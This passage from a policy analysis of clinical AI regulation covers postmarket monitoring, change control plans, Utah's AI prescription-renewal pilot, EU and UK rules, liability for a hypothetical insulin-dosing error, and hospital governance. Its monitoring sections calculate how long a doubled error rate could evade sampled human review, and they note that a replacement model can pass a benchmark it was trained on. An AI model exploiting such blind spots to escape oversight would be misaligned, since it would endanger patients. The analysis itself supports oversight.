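The most consequential question in the FDA's paper is whether to accept "greater premarket uncertainty" about benefits and risks in exchange for closer monitoring after launch. Innolitics, which has advocated this approach since 2024, argues that a premarket study tests only one version of a product in one group of patients, months before launch, and that the expense can bankrupt a young company with no income yet. It argues that monitoring continues as the product and its patients change, and can find failures that nobody predicted. Innolitics sells engineering and regulatory services to companies that would benefit from this approach, but its points are reasonable.

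Monitoring also has the advantage of covering more cases. A service with 100,000 outputs a month handles more cases in a day than a study of 3,000 patients does in total. A failure that affects one patient in 10,000 could easily not occur in that study, but would occur about ten times in the service's first month. Delaying use can also harm patients, particularly those who would otherwise get no care.

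Requiring evidence before sale protects patients from harm, whereas monitoring finds problems only after patients have encountered them. Accepting less evidence before sale in exchange for monitoring afterwards is worthwhile if someone notices problems quickly, recognises their cause and can stop the product. Lenz says the FDA's device centre already has guidance that allows some questions about effectiveness to wait until after launch, but has been reluctant to use it.

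### How long a doubling could go unnoticed

The FDA suggests that independent clinicians could review a sample of outputs. If a product makes a serious error in 0.1% of outputs and clinicians review 500 a month, they will find an average of 0.5 errors a month (500 × 0.001), or one every two months.

If an update doubles the error rate, they will find one error a month on average. There is still a 37% chance that the sample from the first month after the update contains none, and a single error would look like bad luck.

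After 18 months, the clinicians will have reviewed 9,000 outputs. They would expect nine errors at the old rate and 18 at the new rate. They could raise an alarm at 15 or more errors. The probability of an alarm would then be about 4% if the rate had not changed and about 79% if it had doubled. So a clinic that wants few false alarms would need about a year and a half to have a good chance of detecting the change. In that time, the doubling would cause 1,800 additional serious errors in a service with 100,000 outputs a month.

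The clinic could respond sooner by raising an alarm after four errors in any quarter. It would then detect a doubling after eight or nine months on average, but would still miss it for more than a year about 18% of the time. It would also raise a false alarm about once every four years.

These figures assume that reviewers recognise every serious error. If they catch 60%, they must review 15,000 outputs to find as many errors, which takes 30 months. Reviewing more outputs each month is faster but expensive, as this table shows for reviewers who catch every serious error.

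| Outputs reviewed each month | Time to review 9,000 | Review time each month, at two minutes per output |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 18 months | 17 hours |
| 2,000 | 4.5 months | 67 hours |
| 10,000 | 27 days | 333 hours |

The clinic could detect a rise in serious errors with fewer reviews by focusing on the outputs most likely to contain them. Suppose 0.1% of all outputs contain a serious error, and insulin changes make up 5% of outputs but contain 80% of these errors. The serious error rate among insulin changes is then 1.6%. Reviewing 500 of them a month would find about eight errors, so the clinic could detect a doubling of the rate in about five weeks. It would still need a smaller random sample of all other outputs, because a new kind of error might appear there.

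Repeating the original benchmark can be faster still. If an update raises a product's failures from 50 to 100 on a set of 1,000 deliberately difficult test cases, the maker can find out overnight. In 2024, Innolitics proposed a nightly check using artificial test cases matched to each hospital. But a fixed benchmark can't detect changes in the patients. If a clinic starts treating more people with kidney disease and the product's care gets worse as a result, its score will stay the same.

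The FDA also asks whether AI supervisors could do some of the monitoring. An AI supervisor could check all 100,000 outputs each month, though it would miss any errors that both it and the product make. The best arrangement would therefore combine automatic checks, frequent benchmarks and human review of dangerous actions.

### Harm that never reaches the maker

A reviewer can judge an output but often can't see what happened to the patient. As with Doctronic's renewals, a hospital that later treats the patient may not know software was involved, and the company may never hear about any harm.

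Reporting rules don't close this gap. US manufacturers must tell the FDA about deaths and serious injuries that their devices may have caused, but only after they learn of them. Hospitals must also report, but doctors' offices don't have to. Reporting also depends on clinicians recognising that software contributed to the harm, which is much harder with bad advice than with a broken pump. In *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (2025), Babic and colleagues examined FDA reports on about 950 AI devices and concluded that the existing system can't properly assess their safety.

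If only one serious harm in ten is reported to the maker, an increase from 20 to 40 harms will look like an increase from two to four. The maker could mistake this for chance, and a change in the number of reports could also mean that people are reporting a different share of harms. A company that makes little effort to find harms may even appear safer than one that phones its patients to ask about them.

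Missing outcome data affects some products more than others. The diabetes agent receives glucose readings every day, so it can detect many dangerous lows soon after a dose change. A blood pressure programme could collect patients' readings at home, but would need hospital records to identify falls and kidney failure. A general chatbot may receive no data after the conversation ends. Regulators should therefore allow more uncertainty before launch only if the maker can show how it will learn about the outcomes that matter.

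Arnold & Porter report that the FDA asks how makers, clinicians and health care institutions should divide the work of monitoring. None of them can do it alone, because the maker knows when it changed the software and the hospital knows which patients returned as emergencies. An effective agreement would require them to share this information and would give someone the authority to switch the product off.

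### Change control plans and their limits

A predetermined change control plan lets a maker get certain changes approved in advance. US law has explicitly allowed such plans since 2022. The plan describes the proposed changes, explains how the maker will develop and test them, and assesses their benefits and risks. If a change stays within the plan and passes the tests, the maker can release it without a new application.

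For example, a company might plan to retrain its chest X-ray software on images from another type of scanner. It could promise to release the update only if the software still finds at least 95% of collapsed lungs and doesn't produce more false alarms. The FDA would review both the change and the test in advance.

Planning an update in advance is harder when the update is a new foundation model. A maker may know that it will want to replace the model within a year, but not how the replacement will behave. A plan could require the replacement to pass the original benchmark, but it might still fail in a way the benchmark doesn't cover, or its training data might have included the test cases. A private set of cases would help, but someone has to keep adding new ones.

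Repeated updates also give a bad version more chances to pass. If a test wrongly passes 5% of worse versions and a maker tests 12 such versions, there is a 46% chance that at least one will pass. Small losses can accumulate too. If a plan allows each version to score half a point lower than the previous one, the score could fall by five points over ten updates. Makers should therefore compare every version with the one the FDA authorised, which is the baseline the agency intends.

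A supplier may also change its model without asking the maker of the product that uses it. The maker can sign a contract that keeps one version available and requires notice of changes. But Legal 500's *What Investors Should Be Asking Before They Fund An AI-Enabled Medtech Company* (2026) warns that suppliers may discontinue a model, restrict its use in health care or change their terms. A clinic then has to accept a new model or lose the product. The maker of an agent that manages insulin needs a fallback, such as returning dose decisions to the doctor until it has tested the replacement model.

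A change control plan also can't change a product's intended use. If the FDA authorises an agent to recommend doses for a doctor's approval, the maker can't use the plan to remove the need for that approval.

### Two American routes around full review

Some software never needs FDA authorisation. US law excludes certain decision-support tools for health professionals from the definition of a medical device. To qualify, a tool must support the professional's judgement, and the professional must be able to independently check the basis for its recommendation. The exclusion doesn't cover software that analyses medical images or signals, or software that advises patients. In its January 2026 update to the guidance on these tools, the FDA said it wouldn't enforce device rules for some tools that offer a single recommendation, if only one option is clinically appropriate.

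A text-based tool that explains to a doctor why it suggests a lower drug dose could therefore avoid review, while a system that also interprets the patient's heart tracing could not. An agent that changes the dose itself also falls outside the exclusion because it replaces the doctor's decision. The exclusion's weak point is its requirement that a doctor be able to check the recommendation, because the trial in Pakistan suggested that a doctor who can check it may not do so.

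The other route is the TEMPO pilot, which the FDA announced in December 2025 alongside Medicare's ACCESS payment model. The agency planned to select up to ten device makers in each of four clinical areas, including heart, kidney and metabolic disease. A participating maker can ask the FDA not to enforce certain requirements, including authorisation before sale, while it supplies a device for ACCESS patients and reports how the device performs.

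TEMPO comes closest to testing the trade that the FDA describes in its discussion paper. The small number of makers limits the potential harm, and ACCESS already requires participants to measure outcomes such as blood pressure. But these measurements can miss rare harm, such as serious falls in one patient in 1,000, so the FDA should also require makers to collect data on hospital admissions and deaths.

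### Europe and the United Kingdom

The European Union requires more independent review before sale than the United States does. Under the EU's Medical Device Regulation, software that informs diagnosis or treatment generally belongs in at least class IIa, and in a higher class if a wrong decision could cause serious deterioration or death. A notified body (an organisation that national authorities have approved to assess products) must review any product in class IIa or above. A tool that suggests a dose to a doctor can therefore need outside review in the EU even if it is exempt in the United States.

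EU law doesn't forbid clinical AI from acting autonomously. ChestLink received its European certificate even though it reports some normal X-rays without a radiologist. A closed-loop treatment device, which measures a patient and adjusts treatment by itself, is in the highest risk class, class III. It is less clear how these rules apply to an agent that rewrites a prescription but leaves the patient to inject the drug.

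The EU's AI Act adds requirements for high-risk systems, including most AI devices that need review by a notified body. Makers must manage data quality, keep logs, monitor the product after sale and make human oversight possible. The oversight must match the system's risk, autonomy and setting, but a person doesn't have to approve every action. The act's version of a change control plan lets makers describe future changes in the first assessment, so that those changes don't count as substantial modifications.

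The 2026 Omnibus delayed these requirements. According to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), the new dates are December 2, 2027, and August 2, 2028. The earlier date applies to uses that the act lists separately, including emergency patient triage, and the later one applies to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The device regulation remains in force during the delay, so clinical AI is still regulated.

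In December 2025, the European Commission also proposed a larger change, which would move medical devices to a different part of the AI Act. Most of the high-risk requirements would then no longer apply to them directly, but the Commission could add AI requirements through device law. This would spare makers some duplicate paperwork, but patients would lose protection if the Commission didn't carry over the requirements on logs and oversight.

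In Great Britain, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) still mainly applies older device regulations. These place much software in the lowest risk class, where makers can declare that their own products meet the rules. The agency also accepts many products with European certification. Stricter monitoring rules took effect in June 2025.

Since 2024, the MHRA has run a programme, the AI Airlock, to study products that fit these rules badly. Its first group included tools that use language models for radiology reports and clinical guidelines, and a platform for monitoring AI in hospitals. Companies work with the regulator and the health service to find out what evidence such products need. Officials call the Airlock a regulatory sandbox, but taking part doesn't authorise a product for general use. It therefore gives makers less freedom than Utah's programme or TEMPO.

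The MHRA set up a National Commission on the Regulation of AI in Healthcare in September 2025 to recommend a new framework. The commission asked for evidence on whether the current rules are sufficient, how to keep patients safe as products change, and how to divide responsibility. Its recommendations don't change the law by themselves.

The diabetes agent shows how the present rules differ.

| Rules | Agent explains a suggested dose to a doctor | Agent changes the dose itself |
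|---|---|---|
| Ordinary US rules | Possibly exempt, if the doctor can check the reasons | Needs FDA authorisation |
| TEMPO | No need to take part if exempt | The FDA may waive authorisation while the maker collects data |
| European Union | Review by a notified body | Review by a notified body, with oversight that suits its autonomy |
| Great Britain | Regulated as a device, possibly in the lowest class | Regulated as a device, with no separate route for agents |

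The doctor's signature therefore makes the biggest difference in the United States. A company could launch the agent there as an exempt adviser, collect thousands of examples of doctors accepting its suggestions, and then ask to remove the requirement that doctors approve them. The FDA should treat this as an application for a new product, because examples of doctors agreeing with the agent don't show what would have happened to patients if their doctors hadn't caught its mistakes.

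## Who may authorise clinical AI and who answers for harm

In the United States, the federal government decides which medical products companies may sell, and the states decide who may practise medicine. The FDA reviews an insulin pump before it goes on sale, and a state licensing board can discipline the doctor who prescribes it, but neither regulates both. This division works well as long as products don't make decisions that require a medical licence.

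Software that renews prescriptions is meant to treat disease, which fits the federal definition of a medical device. It also decides whether a patient should stay on a drug, which states treat as practising medicine. Both levels of government could therefore regulate it, but each could also leave it to the other.

### The FDA's distance from Utah

When Utah's programme with Doctronic became public in January 2026, the FDA declined to comment and said the matter fell outside its purview, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah*, citing Politico. Zach Boyd, who runs the state's AI office, said Utah was looking after its own authority and the FDA would work out its position. By July the agency had signalled that it didn't plan to intervene, the Associated Press reported in *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026). Lowell Schiller, a former chief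 counsel of the FDA, told Politico that the agency might keep deferring to states, as it has with medical marijuana, or might later require authorisation. If it did require authorisation, Doctronic might have to stop even if Utah were satisfied with it.

The FDA's statement is hard to reconcile with its August discussion paper, whose examples include software that prescribes antibiotics on its own. The paper doesn't settle whether such a function is a device. But it would be odd for the agency to rank the risks of functions it thinks it can't regulate.

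Utah can waive its own laws but not federal drug law, which allows a pharmacy to dispense a prescription drug only on the order of a practitioner "licensed by law" to administer it. A drug dispensed without such an order counts as misbranded. Winship Cancer Institute's *Researchers explore legal and ethical questions raised by Utah AI prescription pilot* describes an article in which Cohen and Parikh ask whether AI prescribing breaks this rule.

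Utah seems to hold that a doctor still issues every prescription. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy says in its *Frequently Asked Questions* that each one is issued under the licence of a physician, who approves it directly or through a protocol that physicians set for the software. Direct approval in the first phase easily fits the federal rule. In the third phase, the doctor may never see the request, so a court could doubt that this doctor issued the prescription.

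### What Utah waived

The AI office can't waive a rule unless the agency that regulates the field also signs. For Doctronic, that agency was the Division of Professional Licensing. The Medical Licensing Board only advises the division, as the Utah Department of Commerce reminded the board's members when it refused to suspend the programme.

The agreement that the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy signed contains three main waivers:

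- Doctronic's software may authorise renewals, and the division won't pursue the company for practising without a licence.
- The software meets several duties of telehealth providers if it follows the agreed interview and escalation steps. It doesn't have to keep medical records and make them available to patients.
- The division won't discipline a doctor merely for being the named prescriber on a renewal, provided the doctor relied on the software and had no direct contact with the patient.

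The third waiver conflicts with the AI office's public assurance that licensing standards for the responsible professionals are "untouched". Physicians' organisations want a doctor to answer for each decision partly because a doctor can lose their licence. In this programme a doctor's name appears on the prescription, but the state has promised not to act against the doctor's licence for that alone.

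Doctronic's agreement with Utah leaves injured patients free to sue in the ordinary courts. It does not provide for restitution to users, although Utah law lets such agreements do so, according to JD Supra's *Utah Approves AI for Prescription Refill Process as States Test AI Governance*. Doctronic must also protect the state's offices from claims that arise from its work. Either side can end the agreement at any time, which also ends the waivers. The first term ran until October 2026, with no automatic extension.

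Michelle Mello's worry about scope creep, set out in *JAMA Health Forum*, is relevant because the director of the AI office can amend Doctronic's safety protocol in writing after consulting the division. The changes announced so far have made the programme stricter. Each group of medicines now needs 250 reviewed prescriptions of its own before it can leave the first phase, and the state has dropped two drugs, flecainide and the headache drug butalbital. But the director could use the same power to loosen the protocol.

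Public Citizen argues in Worst Pills, Best Pills (2026) that medical boards, not commerce departments, should decide when AI may provide care. Boards know more about medicine, but the doctors on them may be judging a competitor. In 2015 the US Supreme Court ruled against North Carolina's dental board, made up mostly of practising dentists, after it had driven cheaper teeth-whitening businesses out of the market. Utah's medical board now has a working group that reviews AI proposals before the state approves them. The state could also publish the group's written opinion on each proposal, which would give the board influence without a veto.

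### Who would pay an injured patient in Utah

Mello's other main criticism, TechTarget reports, is that the contract leaves Doctronic's accountability unclear if a prescribing error injures someone. Normally the doctor who signs a prescription is responsible for it. In an interview with Marketplace, summarised by Stanford Law School, she said courts haven't decided whether a company that supplies an AI prescriber has the same responsibility, mostly because no one has asked them to rule on it. She isn't hostile to the programme. In *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals*, Mello points out that patients who email for a renewal are asking doctors for unpaid work, and concludes that the pilot deserves "thoughtful analysis".

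Doctronic has malpractice insurance that holds its software to the same standard of accountability as a physician, according to Becker's Hospital Review. But a liability insurer generally pays only if the company is liable or chooses to settle, so the policy doesn't resolve Mello's question. Its usefulness also depends on how much it covers and what it excludes.

Utah has responded to some of this criticism. Slides the state prepared for the board list changes to the terms and conditions to clarify liability. The AI office now says that companies can't broadly disclaim liability for medical harm, and that each must carry malpractice insurance covering AI or insure itself before it enrols a patient. The terms signed in October 2025 required Doctronic to have adequate financial resources but didn't mention insurance. Self-insurance is the weak part of the present rule, because a judgment of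 several million dollars that a large hospital system can pay from its own funds may bankrupt a start-up.

### Other states and Congress

Texas and Wyoming have also created schemes that relax rules for AI companies, and legislators in Iowa, Idaho and other states have been preparing bills to license medical AI services. The Insider's *В штате США Юта ИИ будет выписывать рецепты без надзора человека*, a Russian summary of the Associated Press's reporting, says that many of these bills draw on the Cicero Institute's model law. The bills would require audits of systems that diagnose or prescribe without supervision, according to PYMNTS's *States Move to License AI Doctors as the FDA Steps Back*. If passed, they would be permanent, unlike Utah's waivers, which expire.

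Some states are moving the other way. In August 2025 Illinois banned AI from making therapeutic decisions or conducting therapy by itself. *Resolution 1 (A-26)* (2026), a proposal to the American Medical Association (AMA), asked the association to draft model laws against AI replacing physicians in prescribing and against independent licences for AI "providers". The proposal would be hard to reconcile with the AMA's later view that AI can earn clinical authority through evidence.

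In Congress, the Healthy Technology Act would settle who counts as a practitioner. It would allow AI to prescribe a drug if a state had authorised it and the FDA had approved, cleared or otherwise authorised the technology. Representative David Schweikert introduced the current version in January 2025, and the House referred it to a committee. Congress hadn't enacted the bill by July 2026, when the Associated Press reported that federal law still didn't allow AI programs to handle prescriptions. The bill will lapse if it hasn't passed when the present Congress ends in January 2027.

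The bill's two conditions would close the gap between federal and state authority, since neither government could leave the whole decision to the other. Doctronic would currently meet only one of them, because the FDA says it hasn't authorised any AI chatbot, according to The Insider.

### A wrong insulin dose within the doctor's limits

Suppose the 64-year-old woman in the first section takes 20 units of basal insulin a night, and her doctor lets the diabetes agent raise the dose by up to two units at a time and six units a month. A hospital in another town finds that her kidney function has fallen sharply and sends the result as a scanned letter. The agent's search tool can't read scans, so the agent relies on an older, normal result. It adds two units, and two more a week later. Both changes are within the doctor's limits, but her blood sugar drops dangerously overnight, and she falls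 and breaks her hip.

In US law, an injured patient could bring two main kinds of claim. For negligence, she must show that someone owed her a duty of care, fell below the standard of a reasonable person or professional in that position, and so caused her injury. For product liability, she must show that a defect in the product caused her injury. The details vary by state.

| Possible defendant | Her best argument | The defendant's best reply |
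|---|---|---|
| Doctor who set the limits | A careful doctor would have required a recent kidney test before any increase | The limits were cautious, and nobody had warned that the agent couldn't read scans |
| Doctor who approved each dose, if the clinic required approval | The doctor made the decision and could have opened the letter | A reasonable doctor would have relied on the agent's summary |
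| Doctor named on the prescription who never saw the case | A prescriber takes responsibility for the prescription | There was no real doctor–patient relationship |
| Hospital | It connected the agent to the record without testing whether outside results reached it | It followed the maker's instructions |
| Product maker | A safer design would have blocked the increase until someone read the letter | The instructions listed this limitation |
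| Model supplier | Its model ignored signs that a result was missing | The maker's search tool caused the error |

Like a doctor who writes standing orders for a nurse, the doctor who set the limits isn't automatically liable for every mistake, but can be negligent in choosing the limits or in supervising. There is little established practice for judging how a doctor uses a new kind of agent, so the case would depend heavily on expert witnesses. Requiring the doctor to approve each dose would make the claim against that doctor easier to prove, but it would make the patient safer only if the doctor opened the letter, which automation bias makes doubtful.

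A hospital is usually liable for its employees' negligence. An agent isn't an employee or a legal person, so this rule doesn't clearly cover the agent's mistakes. The patient would do better to show that the hospital itself was careless. If nurses had already reported that the agent missed scanned letters and nobody had acted, she would have a strong case.

She would probably claim a design defect against the maker. Many states expect the patient to show that a reasonable alternative design existed, and she could point to a simple rule that stops dose increases while the record contains an unread document. A random mistake by a language model would be harder to prove as a defect. Every copy of the software is the same, so the mistake isn't a flaw in one unit, like a cracked valve in a pump. She would need an expert to show how the maker could have prevented it at a reasonable cost.

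The maker could also argue that software isn't a product. US courts have disagreed about this. In 2020 a federal appeals court held that a tool for assessing the risk of releasing defendants before trial wasn't a product under New Jersey law. In 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed product liability claims over the design of a chatbot app to proceed. Makers of prescription devices can often meet their duty to warn by warning the doctor, but that defence is weaker if the agent adjusts doses without the doctor seeing the changes.

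A device maker's liability also depends on its route through the FDA. The Supreme Court has held that federal approval under the strictest process blocks many state claims against the maker, while 510(k) clearance, which UpDoc has, generally does not. A company that skips federal review gets to market sooner but gives up a possible defence.

The model supplier would probably not be liable in this case. Under a common rule, the supplier of a component is liable if the component is defective, or if the supplier took a substantial part in building it into the final product and doing so caused the defect. If the model had read the letter and output the wrong number, the patient would have a better claim. But the supplier would reply that it sold a general model and the maker decided to use it for insulin.

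Causation could be as hard to prove as fault. The defendants might say that she skipped dinner, or that a doctor would have made the same increase. Detailed logs could show what the agent searched and when. Xie and colleagues warn that no single person may control or understand the output of a system with several agents. They also describe research on human–AI teams in which people tended to get the blame for failures while the system got the credit for successes. A jury might likewise blame the doctor, whose actions are easier to understand than the software's.

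Even if she wins, she may not receive the full amount. Suppose a jury awards $600,000 and assigns 20% of the fault to the doctor, 30% to the hospital and 50% to the maker. In some states she could collect the whole sum from the hospital. Utah generally limits each defendant to its own share, so if the maker were bankrupt and uninsured, she would lose $300,000.

In November 2026 the AMA adopted a policy that the vendor, manufacturer or distributor, not the physician, should be liable when a defective clinical AI product harms a patient, according to NewsBreak's *AMA Seeks Legal Protection for Doctors Who Reject AI Advice*. The AMA also wants laws to protect doctors who decline to use AI or to follow its advice. The liability policy is fair if the defect is an unreadable scan that nobody told the doctor about, but it shouldn't excuse a doctor who set careless limits, because the maker had no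 control over them.

### The European Union's new liability rules

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive removes some of these uncertainties for products that go on the market after December 9, 2026. It covers software, including AI that runs on a company's own servers. The injured woman wouldn't have to show that the maker was careless, only that the product was defective and that the defect caused her injury.

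A court could also order the maker to disclose relevant records if her claim was plausible, and could presume a defect if the maker refused. If technical complexity made the case excessively difficult to prove, the court could presume the defect, the causal link or both once she had shown they were likely. The maker could try to rebut these presumptions.

The maker stays responsible for defects caused by later updates it controls or by its failure to supply a necessary safety update. A model supplier can also be liable if its model is a defective component. If several companies are liable for the same injury, the patient can claim the full amount from any of them. This protects patients much better than a rule that limits each company to its share, at least when one of the companies can pay.

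The directive doesn't apply to medical care itself. A claim that the doctor set poor limits, or that the hospital failed to supervise, still depends on national law. The European Commission proposed a separate directive to make fault-based claims involving AI easier to prove, but withdrew it in 2025.

### What hospitals are asked to do

US hospitals have no federal rulebook for AI agents, so industry groups have been writing guidance, as Vaidya (2026) notes in *AMA releases governance framework for agentic AI in healthcare*. Kallur reports that the AMA's framework separates what an AI is able to do from what it is permitted to do, and assigns accountability according to each party's authority, control, knowledge of the risks and ability to prevent harm. In the insulin case, this would put much of the responsibility on a maker that knew about the unread scans. The framework isn't binding,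 and a court could divide responsibility differently.

The Joint Commission, which accredits more than 22,000 US health care organisations, published AI guidance with the Coalition for Health AI in September 2025. The guidance covers governance, privacy, data security, monitoring, reporting of safety events, bias and training. It is voluntary, but hospitals tend to take the Joint Commission's advice seriously because many depend on its accreditation for Medicare payments.

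The most practical of these documents is a white paper from Duke University by Joyce, Economou and Silcox (2026), *AI Safety in Health Systems*. Together with other proposals, it suggests five basic duties:

- Keep an inventory. A hospital should have a searchable list of every clinical AI tool, its purpose, its intended users and the conditions for its use. Otherwise a department can introduce an agent that nobody else knows about.
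- Limit permissions. Prakash and colleagues would make ending an agent's access part of retiring it.
- Name an owner. Joyce and colleagues want one person who knows the clinical work and another who knows the technology, even if the hospital bought the tool. A separate team should oversee them.
- Collect incident reports. Staff need a way to mark that AI may have contributed to an error, including one that someone caught in time. Patients can rarely report this themselves, because they often don't know that the hospital used AI.
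- Be able to stop. The hospital needs a plan for pausing or removing a tool in an emergency, and someone with the authority to do it.

In the diabetes agent example, a nurse who found the unread letter before the second insulin increase would report it, and the agent's owner could pause all insulin changes that day. The hospital could then search for other patients with scanned results. Without an owner, the report might go to a general safety office unfamiliar with the agent.

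Contracts can support these duties. Mayer Brown's *Contracting To Address Agentic AI Governance* (2026), which isn't specific to medicine, advises companies to secure audits and technical controls, and to agree in advance who is liable for an agent's actions. Such a contract determines how the hospital and the maker share the cost, but it generally can't take away a patient's right to sue either of them, since the patient never signed it.

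### How many hospitals do this

*Implementing AI in Academic Medicine* reports a 2025 survey by CHIME, an association of health IT executives, and the company Censinet, in which 84% of US health systems had an AI steering committee but only 10% had an automated inventory of the tools in use. Some of the others may keep a list by hand, which is enough for five tools, but a list of 200 will soon be out of date.

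In a January 2025 *Health Affairs* paper, Paige Nong and colleagues used a 2023 survey of about 2,400 hospitals to study local testing. Around 65% of the hospitals used AI or other predictive models. Of those, 61% had checked the models' accuracy on their own patients' data, and 44% had checked for bias. Hospitals with more money and technical staff were more likely to run these checks.

These figures are old for such a fast-moving field, and testing may have become more common since. But hospitals reported on their own testing, and a hospital could report a check after looking at a few dozen cases. The survey also concerned predictive models, which are easier to test than agents that take a series of actions.

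### Whether smaller hospitals can manage

Joyce and colleagues warn that the cost of AI oversight and the shortage of staff who understand AI could widen the gap between rich and poor health systems. Suppose a hospital uses 20 clinical AI tools, each has two major updates a year, and staff test every update on 300 local cases at ten minutes per case. That takes 2,000 hours a year, or one full-time job. Ten hospitals that used the same tools could split the work and spend 200 hours each, but an independent rural hospital would have to do all 2,000 hours itself.

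A small hospital may also have too few patients for a local study. If the diabetes agent makes 20 dose changes a month, collecting 300 would take 15 months, and by then the maker would probably have replaced that version. Requiring every hospital to run the same local study would therefore push small ones to give up useful tools or sign forms about tests they hadn't really done.

Dividing the work would make more sense. The maker or a regional network could run the large studies of accuracy and rare errors, ideally including patients from small hospitals. Each hospital would then check only what is specific to it, such as whether the agent can find outside test results and whether its alerts reach someone at night. Testing the agent on thirty invented patients, at ten minutes each, would take five hours, and one of those patients could have a scanned kidney result.

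The ability to stop an agent is harder to share. If an agent that adjusts insulin for 400 patients develops a fault and the hospital switches it off, clinicians have to take over those patients the same day. A hospital that adopted the agent because it lacked clinicians might leave it running instead. Small hospitals should therefore let an agent manage only as many patients as their staff, or a partner hospital under contract, could take over at short notice.
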